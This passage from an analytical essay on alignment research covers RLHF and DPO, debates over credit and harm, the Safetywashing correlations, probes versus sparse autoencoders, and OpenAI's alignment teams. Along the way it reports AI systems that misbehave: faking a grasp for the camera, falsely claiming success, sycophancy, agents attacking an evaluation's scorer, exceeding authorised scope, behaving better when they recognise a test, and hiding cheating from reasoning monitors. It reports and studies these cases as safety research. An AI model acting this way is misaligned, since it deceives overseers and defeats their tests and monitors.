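Other researchers soon found ways to simplify RLHF. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. They started from the best possible model under the drift penalty. For that model, the reward of an answer equals β log[π(y)/ρ(y)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given question. The shared term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, which leaves

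P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log[π(a)/ρ(a)] − β log[π(b)/ρ(b)])

Researchers can therefore adjust the language model directly until this formula fits the comparisons. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made a twice as likely as before and b half as likely. The formula then predicts that two thirds of people prefer a. If the real share is higher, training continues to make a more likely and b less likely.

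A later variant, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (2024), only needs each answer to be labelled good or bad, and such labels are often easier to collect than comparisons. Another, IPO, drops the assumption that people's choices reflect an underlying numerical reward.

These variants spread well beyond alignment research. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper about adapting language models to other languages, mentions all three in a short background passage. That passage credits Ouyang and colleagues with formally setting out RLHF and does not mention the 2017 work. This is a small example of the pattern Merton described, in which people credit an idea to whoever passed it on to them. Readers can still find the 2017 work through Ouyang and colleagues, who cite it.

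By 2025, learning from preferences was one of several stages of training. DeepSeek rewarded its model R1 for correct answers and, in a final stage, also used preference-based reward models to make it more helpful and less harmful. In 2022, Anthropic had shown that a language model could make many of the comparisons by following written principles. Anthropic still relied on such a document in 2026, a "constitution" for its model Claude. People influence the behaviour of these systems partly by writing and revising the principles, so annotators make fewer of the judgements directly.

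The largest companies publish few details of how they train their newest models, so outsiders can't measure how much of a 2026 model's behaviour comes from human comparisons. But the basic method has clearly been in steady use, and people outside alignment research have developed it further. By the definitions used for dissolved fields, machine learning has absorbed the method, even though alignment research continues under its own name.

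### Whether it would have happened anyway

The credit test depends on how much machine learning would have used the method without alignment researchers. Several groups were already working on similar ideas. Julia Kreutzer and colleagues used human ratings to train a translation system in 2018. In 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser on human ratings, at about the same time as Ziegler and colleagues. The drift penalty came from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. On this evidence, somebody else would have combined the parts, although these projects were small and none had led to a general-purpose chatbot by 2022.

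Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, largely accepts this. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he says that RLHF would have arrived sooner or later, but that doing it earlier was still useful. He recalls that before 2017 most researchers he spoke to, including many in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. He expected simple RLHF to run into serious trouble, and wanted it working so that people could start on the remedies. One was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question that would otherwise be too hard.

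He also admits the head start was less useful than he had hoped. He had expected debate and related methods to show interesting results on fairly small models, but was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He thinks this is the best argument against the value of the early work, since alignment researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

Critics say the work did harm because it made AI more profitable and so sped up its development. One critic, in the comments on Christiano's essay, thinks that RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. He adds that apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded, no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had set up RLHF by then. DeepMind had in fact described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months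 before ChatGPT appeared. But Sparrow is weak evidence that anyone would have adopted RLHF independently of OpenAI, because Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's 2019 language project, had moved to DeepMind and worked on it.

Christiano replies that other things mattered much more: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and made it easy for many people to try, and the public had not realised how good language models had already become. He thinks that training it to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well. Two comparisons are relevant to this claim, but neither settles it.

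The first comparison is between two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano has seen tests showing a real but modest improvement, while another commenter found ChatGPT much better at dialogue than the earlier model. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two.

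The second comparison is with the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for threatening and insulting users. The critic uses it as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. But this reading relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot, and another commenter thinks Microsoft simply did the ordinary training badly.

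The two men's numerical estimates differ less than their general statements suggest. The critic puts all investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano estimates that an increase of this size would bring very advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or perhaps up to four weeks if he counts everything that followed from ChatGPT's release. The critic estimates eight to sixteen weeks, because he thinks the money went disproportionately to companies working directly toward such systems and the release started a race between Google and Microsoft. All of these figures are guesses, and they concern ChatGPT as a whole, so the share due to RLHF is smaller.

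Another commenter presents a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answers that most science matters by bringing results forward, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but it means that people who defend the work can't take credit for its benefits while dismissing its harms as inevitable. If alignment researchers brought RLHF forward by two years, they deserve credit for two years of better-behaved models and blame for two years of extra commercial pressure.

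### Whether it met its purpose

RLHF has met the narrow goal set in 2017. Ordinary annotators can now teach a system to write a tactful letter or a clear summary by choosing between examples, without anyone writing a formula for tact or clarity.

The broad goal is harder because a reward model predicts which answers people will prefer when they look at them, and people can misjudge what they see. When OpenAI researchers were training a simulated robot to grasp objects in 2017, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the picture that helped annotators judge depth.

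An invented example shows how sharply the result can depend on the annotators. Suppose a programming assistant can't finish a task. It can admit this or falsely claim success, and before training it does each half the time. Annotators prefer the admission if they notice that the claim is false, and the claim otherwise. If they notice 60% of the time, the admission's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, the fully trained assistant admits failure 98% of the time. If annotators notice only 40% of the time, it falsely claims success 98% of the time. RLHF can therefore work well on tasks that people can check and go badly wrong on slightly harder ones.

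A milder case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the reward that had kept flattery in check. The new reward trained the model to give more of the kinds of answers users liked.

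More recent failures are more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which tests AI systems, concluded in its August investigation that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

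These cases show that a leading company's training as a whole does not yet reliably produce models that stay within the limits people set. They don't show that learning from preferences caused the failures. Companies also train agents with automatic rewards for finishing tasks, which may encourage the agents to look for ways around a test. And outsiders can't compare these models with versions that had no preference training, which might have behaved worse.

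Some researchers nevertheless think the broad goal is within reach. Transformer's article *No, alignment isn't solved*, from the first half of 2026, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

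Their optimism only partly supports RLHF. Garriga-Alonso thinks that language models understand human values fairly well because they learn from huge amounts of human writing before preference training begins. He also argues that companies improve models gradually and can learn from their mistakes. If he is right, some of the good behaviour that people attribute to preference training comes from that earlier learning. The 2017 researchers could not have counted on this, because the systems they trained had learned nothing from human writing.

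Jan Leike, an author of the 2017 paper who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because current models are not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, expects much of the present approach to break down once models far exceed human ability. Annotators would then often be unable to judge what a model had done, like the people who could not tell whether the robot was holding anything.

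RLHF can thus be called a successful first step, or a method that spread while its larger purpose went unmet. The first reading is fair to its developers, who promised a step and delivered one. They also gave later researchers working systems in which to study deception and other failures. But almost any useful technique can count as a step towards a distant goal, as Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver once did, so this reading needs evidence from later work, especially the work RLHF was supposed to make possible on helping people judge answers they cannot check alone. Greenblatt says the basic methods for this have worked better than he expected, but researchers have put less effort into them than he had hoped. That is a reason for some optimism about the next step, although companies have had much stronger commercial reasons to take the first.

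## Which alignment work mainstream machine learning takes up

Mainstream machine learning adopted RLHF quickly because it made chatbots more useful. Some researchers would like the mainstream to absorb the rest of alignment too. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has compared AI with civil engineering, where making sure bridges stay up is part of building them rather than a separate field. If he is right, a separate alignment field is a sign that AI is immature, and the field should eventually disappear as everyone who builds AI takes on its work.

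In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell said the goal should be AI that is "provably aligned" with human values. He hoped for a proof that a machine could not do great harm once it had learned the basics of what people value. He also expected the market to help, because people would stop buying household robots if one found the fridge empty and cooked the cat for dinner. Companies therefore have "a huge economic incentive to get it right". But he did not know whether systems that behaved well would keep doing so as they became more intelligent. This incentive depends on customers seeing a failure, so it is weakest for failures that nobody has seen yet.

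Russell's comparison with bridges also assumes that AI developers work like civil engineers. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, doubts this. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), a set of interviews with people who signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, he says that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not "just build a bridge and let the public try it". If alignment merges into a field without this caution, alignment work may lose it too.

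Civil engineering has safety specialists too. Earthquake engineers study events that most buildings will never experience, and developers often pay for their advice because building codes require it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the similar idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and objects that this would exclude some projects that belong to the field if its purpose is understood more broadly.

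### What a host selects

People in a host field usually adopt methods that help with a problem they already have. An AI company can easily use a method that improves its current product, or one whose effect it can measure on a current model. It has less reason to pay for work on a failure that may appear only in much more capable systems, especially if other people would bear most of the harm.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by the research group Arb, roughly estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, its term for adjusting a model by optimising its output. Most of the industry funds this work. The table uses the review's counts to compare it with other agendas. The middle column is an interpretation.

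| Agenda | Use to a company today | Works listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment after initial training | Better answers from current products | 16 |
| Tests of what models can do | Evidence for decisions about release | 34 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Warning of misbehaviour in current models | 17 |
| Debate between AI systems | Possible help in judging answers that people cannot check | 6 |
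| Agent foundations, the mathematics of goals and agency | Little | 10 |
| Systems that keep their goals when they modify themselves | Little | 4 |

The last column is a poor measure of uptake. The agenda with over 500 staff has only 16 listed works, because companies publish little about how they train their products. Judged by paper counts, agent foundations would seem more than half as popular as this agenda, which is behind every major chatbot. The counts are also approximate. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and say that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", so they probably miss more of the theoretical work. One group complained that its entry listed works that do not exist.

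The compilers also track agendas that stop. They put those without public output during the year at the end of the list and move inactive ones to a "Graveyard", usually after asking the people involved whether the compilers had missed anything. But they also split and merged many categories, and they warn that the classification is specific to one year. An agenda may vanish from the list without being refuted, because it ran out of money, joined a larger agenda or moved inside a company that does not publish.

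Besides work with commercial uses, mainstream machine learning takes up work on problems that current models have begun to show. Alignment researchers worried for years about situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether somebody is testing it, but this had little practical importance while models showed no sign of it. Companies now have to take it into account, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes the test misleading. The review lists 11 works from 2025 on measuring it. This pattern is encouraging only if the first cases of a failure are mild enough to learn from.

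### Measuring safety or measuring capability

Companies like problems they can measure, but a measure of safety may track something else. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens. The title refers to presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety, which is close to co-optation.

The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability tests, such as school mathematics and medical questions. They put the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores, and each model's value on it became its capability score. They scored every safety test so that higher meant safer, then calculated how closely each test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation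 of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means there is no tendency either way, and −100% means one ranking reverses the other.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
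| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoidance of stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoidance of biased guesses | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoidance of harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Refusal to repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

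For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, and they found an average of 67.5% between pairs of their own capability tests. TruthfulQA and ETHICS therefore correlate with capability tests about as strongly as those tests correlate with each other. Several of the researchers had an interest in the outcome, but it did not always favour them. Dan Hendrycks, the senior author, had helped create ETHICS, which came out badly.

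The paper treats anything below 40% as a low correlation, including negative figures. This is reasonable if the question is whether a company could pass off a larger model as a safer one. But −66.8% is a strong correlation. More capable models were clearly more sycophantic, so companies that only made their models more capable would have made sycophancy worse.

The exact figures are also uncertain. Even if the 26 models were unrelated, a measured correlation of 62% would be compatible with a true value from about 31% to 81%, and a measured 33% with one from about −6% to 64%. Many of the models came from the same few families, so the real uncertainty is larger. The difference between ETHICS and sycophancy is far too big to be chance, but chance might explain the difference between Chatbot Arena and Discrim-Eval. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

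Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is the clearest example of how a measure can mislead. Suppose model A answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly but always assigns its answer a 99% probability, while model B answers 60% correctly and always assigns its answer a 60% probability. B is perfectly calibrated and A is overconfident. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A gets 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99², or about 0.10, and B gets 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. A scores better despite its overconfidence because it is right more often. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between Brier score and accuracy, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone. They note that the Brier score can still be useful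 for comparing calibration methods on the same model.

### Absorption or a bad measure

A good safety test can still correlate highly with capability. The companies with the most capable models may also apply the most safety training, in which case capability and safety scores would rise together because the industry had absorbed the safety work.

Suppose a technique raises a model's score on a safety test by 20 points. Without it, a small company's model would score 40 and a large company's more capable model would score 60. If only the large company can afford the technique, the released models score 40 and 80, and half of the gap is due to the technique. If both companies use it, the models score 60 and 80, and the whole gap is due to capability. The more capable model ranks first in both cases, so the ranking doesn't show whether the technique contributed to the gap. Once every company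 uses a technique, comparing their models no longer shows its benefit.

Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots. The correlation with capability was 64.2% for MT-Bench and 69.7% for TruthfulQA. Preference training can't explain these figures, so much of the relationship probably comes from capability. The correlations were higher for chat models, at 78.7% and 81.2%. The increase might reflect absorption, but with so few models it could also be chance. A better test is to train the same base model with and without a safety technique and check whether the safety score changes more than the capability score.

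GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions meant to support experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can get truthful answers from systems that know more than they do. Its role as a safety measure was doubtful, but AI companies adopted it as a standard test of scientific ability. Ren and colleagues report a similar change in the term "scalable oversight", which people increasingly used for giving models feedback on each step of their work and improving their mathematics.

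To prevent such confusion, the paper proposes defining AI safety as research goals that are "empirically separable" from general capability. This conflicts with Russell's ideal. Under a similar rule, research on stronger steel would not count as bridge safety, because stronger steel also lets engineers build longer bridges. The best defence of the rule is that safety money should go where it makes a difference. If companies will improve a property anyway while making their models more capable, an extra safety researcher adds little. That is a good reason to fund something else, but it doesn't make the property irrelevant to safety.

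Some of the same researchers took up the problem in 2025 with a test called MASK. It establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something different, so a model can't pass just by knowing more facts. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This supports their claim that the two can be separated, although they produced the evidence themselves.

### Interpretability and the simpler tool

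Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a neural network. Their most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer the network so people can see how it reaches an answer and notice dangerous plans that don't show in its output.

In the early 2020s many of them put their hopes in sparse autoencoders. When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, x. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild the whole list from a much larger set of patterns:

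x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many patterns at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any given word. Researchers try to name a pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strong. One pattern might respond to legal language and another to errors in computer code.

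A linear probe is a simple way to detect something, such as a harmful request, from a model's internal activations. Researchers collect harmful and harmless requests and record the model's activations x for each. They then find weights w and a constant b for which w·x + b is positive for the harmful requests and negative for the harmless ones.

In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that simple probes did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in requests that differed from those used in training. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others. In January 2026 another Google DeepMind team reported that the company was using probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. The simpler method was easier to put into a product because it needed little compute and did a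 job the company already needed done.

However, somebody who trains a probe has to know what to look for and supply labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders were attractive because they might reveal something nobody had thought to look for. Later in 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that they are still useful for discovering unknown concepts rather than detecting known ones. Google DeepMind's result is therefore good evidence that probes are better detectors, but weak evidence about whether sparse autoencoders can discover unknown concepts.

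Anthropic has used interpretability in its pre-release tests. While evaluating Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal patterns connected with the model's recognition that it was being tested. When they suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes behaved worse. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, which the researchers could not have shown as directly from its answers alone.

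An earlier experiment at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a problem they had not been told about. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but the training data also helped, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The researchers planted the objective themselves, and one that arises by accident may be harder to recognise.

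Some researchers have kept the original aim, while others have changed it. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, describes a newer agenda called pragmatic interpretability, which applies lightweight tools to concrete safety problems "rather than pursuing complete mechanistic reverse-engineering". Its supporters expect these tools to help with problems such as hidden goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly adopted it in December 2025. The change followed disappointing results, so under the rule for dating a field's claims it counts as a retreat from the larger goal, even if it was sensible.

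Other researchers have continued to work on sparse autoencoders and reverse engineering. The survey lists 44 works from 2025 on sparse autoencoders and related methods, and 33 on reverse engineering, compared with 3 under pragmatic interpretability. The last figure understates the amount of practical work, because the survey lists probes, lie detectors and similar tools under other headings. In November 2025 OpenAI researchers also tried a different way to understand whole networks. They trained small language models in which most of the connections were zero, so that the remaining ones were easier to trace. One company's decision about sparse autoencoders therefore did not end interpretability, or even the attempt to understand whole networks.

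### Where OpenAI's alignment teams went

The start and end of a company team are easier to date than those of a research agenda. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

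The team's best-known experiment concerned weak-to-strong generalisation. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so the researchers used a weak model to supervise a strong one. They trained the strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, and measured how much of the gap in ability it recovered:

recovered share = (student − weak supervisor)/(strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

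If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it had evidently done more than copy its supervisor. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, partly because future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a small model.

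Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and said he would keep working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. John Schulman, who had taken over alignment research at OpenAI, followed him to Anthropic in August 2024. Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. The research questions moved with these people, mainly to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and the 2025 survey still lists weak-to-strong generalisation as an active agenda, with four works that year.

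Some of them also stayed at OpenAI. In March 2025 its researchers reported that one model could catch another cheating at programming tasks by reading its written reasoning. They also found that if they trained the second model not to reveal such plans, it could keep cheating without writing about it. This research is close to the Superalignment team's original problem of how people can supervise work they cannot fully check.

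The closure is therefore weak evidence that the ideas failed and stronger evidence of what the company was willing to support. Leike wrote when he left that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to products. His account is one side of a dispute, but it is consistent with how little immediate benefit the agenda offered the company.

In February 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had formed in 2024. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist, and the other members moved to different teams. The team's main job was to help employees and the public understand the company's mission, so we can learn little about technical research from its closure, although someone counting closed "alignment teams" might treat it as a second Superalignment.

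### How the meaning of alignment changed

In the 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, Russell used "value alignment" for the problem that an extremely capable system may cause a disaster by achieving an objective slightly different from what people want. By 2024, many machine-learning researchers used "alignment" for training a language model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Ren and colleagues could therefore treat MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as common alignment tests. But a user's vote for the better of two recipes is no evidence of how either model would behave with more power.

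The two meanings are connected, since a system that can't follow a simple instruction is unlikely to follow a difficult one. But under the narrower meaning, researchers can truthfully say that alignment has improved when only instruction-following has. Among the arguments they consider too intuitive to rely on, Ren and colleagues include the objection that the field has reduced human values to preferences, and preferences to business tasks such as summarising and writing code. The objection's term for the result is "business alignment". The high correlations give this objection some support, at least for the tests Ren and colleagues examined.

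A similar dispute concerns "goal misgeneralization". In a well-known experiment, researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still play well, but it pursued a different goal from the one its designers intended. Machine-learning researchers already used "generalization" for how well a system performs on new examples, so the name presented an alignment problem in familiar terms.

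In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, argues that the translation left out the deeper difficulty, which is that "correct generalization" is not well defined. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so nothing favoured one over the other. On Ngo's account, a perfect learner would have faced the same ambiguity, so calling "go right" a mistake wrongly suggests that a better learner would have avoided it and that more accurate learning is the remedy.

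A defender of the term can answer that the designers' intention supplies the missing standard, since they wanted the program to get the coin and it went elsewhere. This works for a game, where everybody knows what the designers meant, but less well for an AI system in a situation its designers never considered, where they may have had no intention to compare its behaviour with. The term therefore describes the experiment adequately but may obscure the harder form of the problem.

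Ngo criticises his own work on the same grounds. He wrote a paper to explain alignment to deep learning researchers, and he now values that effort much less than he did. He also thinks weak-to-strong generalisation was unpromising from the start because it stayed too close to how machine learning usually frames problems. In his view, alignment researchers should have protected their early ideas from mainstream criticism until those ideas were better developed.

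But Ngo also describes mainstream researchers adopting alignment's concepts. They once thought of goals as reward functions, and the idea of giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language didn't fit naturally into that view. With language models, they had to take up that idea, along with situational awareness. Ngo has the impression that Sutskever turned to alignment research largely because he began to take situational awareness seriously after a talk at OpenAI. Ngo complains that researchers added these concepts without rethinking the rest, so most would struggle to explain why a model follows instructions at all. If he is right, mainstream machine learning took up the concepts as new topics and changed its basic theory very little.

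### The case for contact

Ngo concedes that mainstream researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and better informed about earlier work. For example, machine-learning researchers routinely compare a new method with the simplest existing one. When Google DeepMind did this with sparse autoencoders, a simple probe was the better detector. Without that comparison, the team might have spent several more years on the weaker method.

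Contact with mainstream machine learning can also turn a vague worry into an experiment. Owain Evans and his collaborators wanted to study how a model might come to know about its own situation. They broke this into smaller abilities, including one they called out-of-context reasoning, which is using facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt. In one test, they trained a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot that answers in German, without any examples of its replies. When asked to respond as that chatbot, the model could answer in German. Ngo is less confident in his criticism here, because putting the idea in machine-learning terms seems to have helped Evans and others do interesting research.

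Ngo's advice to protect young ideas also has a drawback. Alignment researchers who avoid mainstream criticism may gain time to develop a good idea, but they may also keep a bad one alive. Ngo himself thinks much of the present alignment community relies on vague concepts, including "scheming" and even "alignment research".

Alignment work benefits most from contact with mainstream machine learning when an experiment on a current model can expose a mistake. Claims about systems that do not yet exist gain less from the field's standards, because critics can show that they are vague or inconsistent but cannot yet observe whether they are true. Such work may need funders who do not expect a product or a good benchmark score in return, as the Macy Foundation was for cybernetics.
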